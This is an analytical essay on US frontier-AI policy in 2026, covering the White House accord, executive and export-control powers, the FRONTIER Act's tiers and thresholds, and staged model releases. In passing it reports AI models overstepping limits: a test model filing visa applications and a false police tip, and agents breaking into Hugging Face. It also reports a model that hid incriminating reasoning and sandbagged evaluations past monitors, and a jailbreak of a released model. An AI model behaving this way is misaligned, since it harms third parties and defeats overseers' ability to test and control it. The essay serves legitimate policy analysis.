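Officials had 60 days to design the framework. On September 9, more than five weeks after that deadline, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), had signatories ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some details but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulators. Voluntary agreements can thus favour incumbents too, and smaller developers may find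 it harder to object to terms they can't read.

In July the administration launched a group for AI developers and essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Officials were still discussing the voluntary tests in November. The law firm Skadden wrote in June that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). A House bill introduced on November 10 would also use the NSA and a 30-day review but make it compulsory, MeriTalk reports.

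In the one-page September accord, the six signatories agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

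At a December 3 meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who started on time could therefore work for a month without those standards to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

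A company that breaks a voluntary promise could still face legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that ignored their own privacy policies. The agency, under Ferguson, is already investigating several AI companies. It would have to show that a company's statements about safety misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which is harder when the promise is vague. The FTC also could not use this power to make a company promise anything.

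Companies that keep the accord also face a legal risk. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its other leaders are Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes the force as a group of advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers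 but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

The force had made its strongest demand on October 9, six days before that meeting. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website between May and August. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the force's leaders announced. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

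Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the government heard about them roughly two weeks later. The force could criticize the delay but had no deadline to enforce. New York's 72-hour rule will be enforced with fines, though an abandoned visa form might not count as a safety incident.

Clayton said on October 17 that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was considering mandatory reporting, but by its November 12 meeting the task force was talking more about incentives. It urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

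Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Bloomberg described it as a way to get AI companies to report their own incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as protection for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Under Geller's account, AI developers would remain as exposed to liability as before.

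Some of this work still depends on Congress. A 2015 statute protects companies from wiretapping and surveillance claims when they share information about digital threats. In November it was due to expire within weeks, and the president could not have extended it by order.

### What existing law lets a president do

An executive order directs government officials, so a president who wants to bind a private company generally has to rely on a statute. Several older statutes could apply to AI developers, although Congress wrote them for other purposes.

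The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders and to hand over information about their industry. He could use it to make a developer test or repair government systems ahead of its other work. It is much less suited to keeping a model off the market. The act bars the president from using his priority powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless that material is scarce and essential to national defence. Wilfully refusing a demand for information carries a penalty of at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is unlikely to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the prison term might deter its executives. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

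One permanent part of the act could reduce the antitrust risk of voluntary agreements. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under a government-supervised agreement that serves national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials have to sponsor the agreement and supervise its meetings, so the process is much more formal than signing a short document at the White House.

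Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings with foreigners. The Act does not cover purely domestic business, and it exempts information and informational materials. Judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok in 2020. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational material too.

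Export controls have been the most powerful tool. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date and lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. Anyone who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison.

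These controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can freely obtain, so they would do little about a model whose developer had already published its weights, the numbers that make it work. They also give the government no general power over what Americans sell to each other at home.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of models, his Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed the directive, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

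Trump's June order did not prevent this, because its disclaimer covers only the voluntary scheme for frontier models and another clause preserves every power agencies already had by law.

The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. From what the company had seen, the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, gives a more serious account, in which the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and raised fears that China could use the model.

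Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But the government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little they could use to check either account.

The speed with which Commerce acted supports people who think the president already has enough power. The case gives weaker support to their claim that avoiding legislation protects American companies. A 30-day review before release would have delayed the models, whereas this order removed them from customers who had already built them into their work. It also affected Americans whom export controls were never meant to cover. If Anthropic had been able to separate its American users from everyone else, it could have kept serving the Americans, and the jailbreak would still have worked for them.

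The legal basis might also fail if challenged in court. Customers of a cloud service receive its output but not a copy of the software, and in earlier guidance the Commerce Department did not treat merely using such a service as an export. Anthropic complied without testing the point in court. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

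### How long a president's rules last

Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023 had more legal force than either of Trump's signed measures. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required such reports every quarter. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

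The testing institute that Biden's administration set up inside the Commerce Department outlasted his order. It became CAISI, and its agreements with developers continued in renegotiated form. The agreements probably lasted partly because both sides gained from them. Voluntary cooperation can therefore outlast a compulsory order, but only for as long as the companies want it. Biden also obtained safety promises from leading AI companies in 2023. ARI accuses the leading developers of weakening promises of this kind.

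Supporters of presidential action can treat easy repeal as an advantage. If the 30-day early-access period proves too short for testing a model, Trump can lengthen it without asking Congress. But there is little sign so far that he will base such changes on evidence. He cut the period from 90 days to 30 after objections about competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), before anyone had tried either length.

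Developers also have to plan further ahead than a president can guarantee a policy will last. Training a team of safety testers or building secure facilities for classified work takes years, and a new president taking office in January 2029 could revoke the policy behind that work on the first day.

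## What the pending bills fix in law and what they leave to others

A statute could give developers rules that outlast a president, but only on the points Congress writes into it. The House proposals on frontier models differ considerably in how many points they cover. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the most detailed text. Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to Lau and colleagues.

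| Decision | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the law covers | Congress sets lines in operations and dollars; an Under Secretary may raise them | Commerce writes the rules for "covered foundation models" | Congress sets two dollar amounts | Still in outline |
| What developers must do | The bill lists the duties; the Under Secretary adds minimum requirements by rule | Give the NSA access before release | Keep a way to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Admit government evaluators |
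| How models are tested | Licensed private bodies propose methods and the Under Secretary approves them | The NSA looks for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Built around incidents, not tests | Evaluators work inside the companies |
| Whether a given model passes | A private body gives an opinion; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | The NSA makes recommendations, which developers must generally carry out | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
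| What sanction follows | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No release until the developer acts on the recommendations | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | No release |
| When the power starts or ends | Several duties start after a year or later; no expiry date | Review lasts 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Rules due after 90 days | Most measures start after 18 months |

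Gottheimer would not leave the testing to private bodies because, he argued in November, outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But his bill lets a developer release a model if the government doesn't finish its review within 60 days. That developer would be freer than one that received a list of repairs just before the deadline.

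Gottheimer's bill also requires a review when a developer substantially modifies a model, which could delay an update by two months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a substantial modification only triggers a new public report. For a company that changes its models every few weeks, the meaning of "substantial" could matter more than the length of the review.

The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test counts only what an operator earned from the system in the previous year, so a model released in March would have no revenue to count. Unless Homeland Security treated each new model as a version of an older system, the law would not cover the newest models for their first months on the market, and developers often replace a model within a year.

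### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. The bill grew out of their broader June draft. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size.

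The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on what the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

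| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of deployment; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
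| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up. Suppose an invented developer called Alder earned $6 billion over the three years and spent $9 billion on AI. Its revenue is $1 billion above the top threshold, but its spending is $1 billion below, so it needs an auditor and a framework but no IVO.

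Alder might not stay there long, because the 36-month window moves forward on the first of every month. If it has been spending $250 million a month and now doubles that, $500 million enters the total each month and $250 million drops out, so the total goes from $9 billion to $10 billion in four months. Alder then has at least 90 days to retain an IVO.

Another hypothetical company, Birch, has spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million, because it sells almost nothing while it works on one very powerful system. It does not qualify even for the middle tier. The bill requires Birch to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders. While Birch keeps the system in-house, it must report serious incidents but does not need a framework, auditor or IVO.

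Birch could therefore own the most capable model in the country and face the lightest duties. This is odd because elsewhere the bill treats internal use as a danger, requiring larger developers to report on it and allowing an emergency order to stop it. The $50 million revenue test was probably meant to spare start-ups, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

The spending test is also open to dispute. A developer can't avoid it by booking a cost as an investment, because the bill ignores accounting treatment. But only spending "attributable" to developing, securing or evaluating AI counts, and many data centers both train models and serve customers. Alder is $1 billion short of the top tier, so how it splits the cost of one large data center could decide whether it needs an IVO. The bill gives no official a clear power to settle this by rule, and the *Section-by-Section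 Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

### What Congress writes and what it leaves to rules

The bill divides the work on safety frameworks among Congress, the regulator and the developer. Congress lists nine subjects that every framework must cover, such as how the developer protects a model's weights from theft. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, then sets minimum requirements by rule and reviews them every year. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards within those limits.

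This official would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- licensing and supervision of IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new disclosures

All three have to go through public notice and comment, and the ordinary procedure can take all 180 days, leaving almost no time for drafting. The Under Secretary faces no consequence for being late. Developers would still have to produce their frameworks after a year, even without the rule on minimum requirements.

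The IVO duty is much easier to delay. It starts up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If the president signs the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules are due on August 28. If the first licence follows in late November, the largest developers have until late November 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first assessment could arrive as late as May 2029, four months into the next presidential term.

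The duty can't start until the Under Secretary licenses someone, so a developer that disliked outside assessment would gain from every month of delay. In the 1984 waste law, by contrast, Congress gave companies a reason to want the regulator to finish. An administration that agreed with the developer could keep the IVO system from starting without breaking any deadline except the one for the rules.

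The fines also may not cover the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. A developer can owe up to $1 million a day for violating the section that contains Congress's list of duties, but the minimum requirements fall under a different section. Trahan's office describes frameworks as having to conform to those requirements, although the list of duties doesn't mention them. A developer with a weak framework could argue that it had covered all nine subjects and owed no fine. Congress could fix this by adding one cross-reference.

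### What an IVO does

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Once licensed, the IVO can demand a developer's unredacted records, access to its systems and interviews with its staff. The IVO assesses the developer's framework, its governance and how the developer reduces the risks it finds, including risks from models that only the developer's employees use.

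The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for each assessment, which must take place at least every six months:

- The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days the IVO signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
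- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and publishes a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report.

If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplement. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who may then issue an emergency order.

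Developers can be fined for refusing access, ignoring a report or failing to publish one, but no clause clearly fines them for leaving a reported problem unfixed. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and the Under Secretary might use that phrase to require developers to fix problems. But the phrase could also refer only to corrections that the IVOs themselves must make. In that case, a developer could keep selling a model after a strongly negative opinion, as long as the danger was not imminent.

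The developer would still face bad publicity and a greater risk of lawsuits. Dean Ball's plan would protect certified developers from some claims, but the FRONTIER Act gives its legal protection to the IVO. If a licensed IVO failed to foresee a catastrophe, people could sue it only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few small firms could get insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, so without some protection there might be no IVOs. But this protection leaves the loss of its licence as the main penalty for an IVO that does careless work.

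An IVO would lose its licence if models it verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. That rewards caution, perhaps too much, because an IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of. An IVO also has a reason to be lenient, since the developer chooses it and can presumably choose another. Congress itself would ban fees that depend on the result for the yearly compliance auditor, but it would leave the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

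### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as reducing risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain attacks or crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

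In its simplest form, a model passes the test if B > p × L, where B is the benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose one evaluator estimates that a model will bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another evaluator puts the chance at 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is little evidence to show which evaluator is right.

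The test also allows a more valuable model to be more dangerous. A model with the same 1 in 100 risk but only $5 billion in benefits would fail. This tradeoff may be reasonable for ordinary products, whose buyers can choose whether to accept the risk, but the people who would die in an epidemic may never have used the model. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer could presumably include its own profits.

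A less obvious problem is that the test compares totals, so a model can pass even when a cheap precaution would make it safer. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe in the first example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. The expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, saving 80 times the safeguard's cost. The definition wouldn't require the safeguard, because the model already passes without it. In negligence cases, courts usually do consider whether a cheap precaution would have reduced the risk. Congress could require developers to take every precaution whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost, in addition to passing the overall test.

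The "acceptable levels" test avoids the mistake of the Delaney Clause, which left regulators no way to ignore a trivial risk. But it comes close to letting whoever estimates the risks decide the main political question, which is how much danger the public should tolerate. The Under Secretary would decide part of it by approving the IVOs' methods, and the IVOs would decide the rest one developer at a time. If two IVOs used different methods, equally dangerous models could get different results.

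### An office created in a definition

One line in the FRONTIER Act's definitions creates the official who would run most of this system, an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs, review incident reports, keep a register of developers and advise on emergency orders. The bill does not set up an office for the Under Secretary, authorize a budget or allow higher pay for technical staff, and the fees the Under Secretary could collect would cover only the cost of the register.

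Critics object that an office with so little legal basis could hardly be ready in 180 days. The June draft would have formally established CAISI inside the Commerce Department under a director chosen by the Secretary, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so the people who already test models for the government would have a role only if the Secretary gave them one.

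The bill's lack of funding and staff would not necessarily stop the new office from working, because Congress often provides money in a separate spending bill and the Secretary could lend the office staff. The method of appointment is harder to defend. The Senate confirms the Commerce Department's existing under secretaries but would not vote on this one. After *Slaughter*, confirmation is among the few ways Congress can still influence who runs a regulator, and the bill gives it up for the post with the most power over AI developers.

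The sponsors' copy of July 22 also shows signs of haste. Its rulemaking section refers to subsections (l), (o), (p), (t) and (v) of section 2, but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. Each letter's position in the alphabet matches a paragraph number, so (l), the twelfth letter, means paragraph 12, which contains the 10^26 threshold. A court would probably work this out, and the official print may have corrected it.

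Two other slips could matter more:

- The clause on fines covers violations of the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which puts no duty on developers. It leaves out the next subsection, which makes developers keep assessment records for five years.
- An "affiliate" is a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or whose relationship to it runs through one. Definitions of this kind usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, this one might not count a parent company that owns a developer outright, which could keep the developer in a lower tier.

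Both would be easy to fix, and the sponsors will have the chance to do so because any bill that doesn't pass by January has to be reintroduced.

### Trahan's revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. Besides protecting stricter state laws, the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. The definition can be vaguer for an audit duty than for a ban, because a developer that misjudges whether its research counts risks a fine over a missing report, while under the Sanders and Casar bill its engineers could risk prison.

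Broadband Breakfast reported that the text of the revised bill had not appeared by late November, so the wording of these provisions, including the one on the Under Secretary's office, was still open. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and he would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

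The biggest change is to preemption. As introduced, the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. "New" could refer to laws passed after the federal one, or to any duty that federal law doesn't already impose. Trahan's office named the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause, but a state could argue that an obligation from 2026 is not new in 2027.

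The clause has no delayed start, unlike the federal duties. If it covered existing laws, a developer could stop following California's rules on safety frameworks the day the president signed the bill and would not need a federal framework for another year.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the main difficulty with a federal floor, which is who decides whether a state law is "more protective". California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, but a state law with a longer deadline might cover more kinds of incident. A judge could compare the two laws clause by clause, keeping the state's longer list of incidents and applying the federal deadline, or compare them as a whole and have to choose one. Congress could avoid some lawsuits by specifying which comparison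 it wants.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, because anyone, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who found that the company was ignoring its own framework could not use that channel unless an incident followed, and the bill would not stop the company from firing someone for reporting. A separate bill from Obernolte and Lieu, the American Leadership in AI Act, includes support for AI whistleblowers.

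After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for new language on containment and wanted the committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The bill already makes "loss of control" of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if no one is harmed. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents during structured testing, it doesn't exempt tests, and it would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours. But none of the nine subjects in a safety framework under the bill covers keeping a model contained while the developer tests it, so the bill does more to get such a breach reported than to prevent one.

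### How a number in a statute ages

Legislators like a threshold such as 10^26 operations because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that needs just over 10^26 operations when the bill passes could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The law would not cover the later models, even though they could do everything the first one could.

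This assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate and that the gains apply equally to dangerous abilities and others. The rate is plausible. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At eight months, the requirement falls to about a third each year. The matching model would escape at either end of the range, because after two years it would need about 3 × 10^25 operations at the slow end and less than 4 × 10^24 at the fast end.

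The largest training runs have meanwhile been growing by a factor of four to five a year, according to another Epoch estimate from 2024. The table is based on the assumption that they quadruple each year from an invented starting point of 5 × 10^26.

| Years after the bill passes | Operations needed to match a model at the line | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
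| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^28 |

If both trends continued, the leading developers' biggest models would stay well above the threshold, and more companies would cross it. After two years, a model at the threshold would use one-eightieth as much computing as the largest training run. The law would then cover models far behind the frontier and still miss low-compute copies of the models that originally worried Congress.

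Whether the training-size threshold for oversight should rise or fall depends on which danger Congress wants to address. It should rise as training runs grow if Congress is mainly concerned about the newest systems, whose abilities nobody understands yet. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a virus, the threshold should fall as smaller training runs become enough to produce that ability.

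The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and wait 180 days before a change takes effect. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the computing threshold.

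An Under Secretary might not even be able to undo an increase. If one official raised the threshold to 10^27 and a successor concluded that this was a mistake, the successor could argue that the power to make a rule normally includes the power to repeal it. A developer would answer that Congress had authorized only increases.

A one-way power is defensible because it stops a regulator from extending its authority to small companies and university laboratories that Congress never meant to cover. But the president can now dismiss almost any regulator, so a president who dislikes the law can shrink its coverage, while one who wants to extend it has to go back to Congress. The Under Secretary would have to show that the exempted models posed no catastrophic risk before raising the threshold, which gives some protection. Congress could also let the threshold move in both directions within a range,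 perhaps with a floor of 10^25.

Lowering the computing threshold could still miss small models trained on the answers of a much larger one. This training can pass on some of the larger model's abilities, but the computing behind the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total. Under the bill, an emergency order would automatically cover later models trained largely on the outputs of a suspended one, but the general definition of a frontier model has no similar provision. Even OpenAI or Google could release a small model of this kind without the report that the bill requires for a frontier model.

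Thresholds set in dollars also become outdated. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year on top of the same gain in efficiency, matching a system at the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would cost about $5.4 million after two years.

### How California and the European Union update their lines

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but leaves changes to legislators. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. Elected officials get regular expert advice, but a recommendation has no legal effect until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. This process is slower than rulemaking, and legislators may ignore the advice, but they can raise or lower the threshold.

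The European Union's AI Act gives more power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it under the strictest rules. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold through a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without a full new vote. The European Parliament or the member governments have three months to block the change, and can extend that to six.

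The EU threshold is also less rigid than the American ones. A developer above it can argue that its model is an exception because it doesn't pose the risks the law is aimed at. The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under the FRONTIER Act, coverage depends only on the threshold.

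The three methods would treat the efficient model in the example differently. After two years it needs 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. After three years it needs 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but the Commission could designate that model alone or lower the threshold for everyone. California's officials could recommend a lower number, and a bill that passed the same year would normally take effect the following January. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only ask Congress to amend the statute.

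Letting a US official designate individual models would close the gap faster than any change to the threshold. But the president could dismiss that official, who would be choosing which companies' models the law covers. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring published test results and a recommendation from outside scientists before any designation. This would take longer, and evaluators would need access to models that the law did not yet cover.

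## Whether legislators can oversee staged releases

Developers often release a powerful model in stages, giving access to more people or loosening restrictions each time. This is known as a staged release. At present, it is mostly the developer who decides whether the evidence justifies moving to the next stage. Many people who want the government involved doubt that Congress could play a useful part, because after the first warning about a model, it can reach paying customers before a bill gets a hearing.

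### How a model moves from staff to the public

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's employees | Whether the model obeys restrictions, and whether the network can contain it if it doesn't |
| Outside testing | Government evaluators and research groups | What the model can do with its safeguards off |
| Selected customers | Vetted organizations, often ones that defend networks | Whether these customers are trustworthy and whether anyone would notice misuse |
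| General access | Paying users and software developers | Whether the safeguards survive people who try to get around them |
| Looser safeguards | The same users, with fewer refusals | What the records of earlier use show about misuse |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through most of these stages in the summer of 2026. On August 7 OpenAI warned that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and said it would bring in government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

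A model reaches OpenAI's critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer underneath. OpenAI designated Astra as critical on September 1.

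Other tests examined whether Astra would misbehave without being told to. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the bait in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. This makes its bait test result less reassuring, since a model that can hide its intentions might also recognize a test and behave well for that reason. OpenAI notes that Astra evaded the monitors largely in tests where people had asked it to.

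For general access, the strength of the safeguards mattered most. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. At Astra's rate, 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past the model's own refusals, and separate filters would have to catch them.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program, and paying users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced hacking abilities were on a slower schedule, with a small group of testers getting them first and more defenders later. The same model could therefore be at two stages of release at once, depending on the user.

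Developers are under pressure to move quickly to the next stage. Users complained about OpenAI's staggered rollout, and chief executive Sam Altman apologized and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

The last stage may be the hardest for a law to cover. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to adjust them. Loosening a filter can let many more people use a dangerous ability without any change to the model. A duty that applies only when a developer releases a new model would not cover this.

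Anthropic stopped at an earlier stage of release with Claude Mythos Preview, another model with strong hacking skills. Its employees started using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior. On April 7, the company announced the model, gave about 50 organizations access to find and fix flaws in important software, and said it did not plan a general release. In May, more than nine weeks after its employees started using the model, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration, one of the first for Congress, according to ExecutiveGov.

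### Twenty-seven days

Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the first warning. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act 15 days before the warning.

| Date in 2026 | Astra | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | In development | The FRONTIER Act is introduced |
| August 4 | Early evaluations | Five senators ask the administration how it evaluates frontier models |
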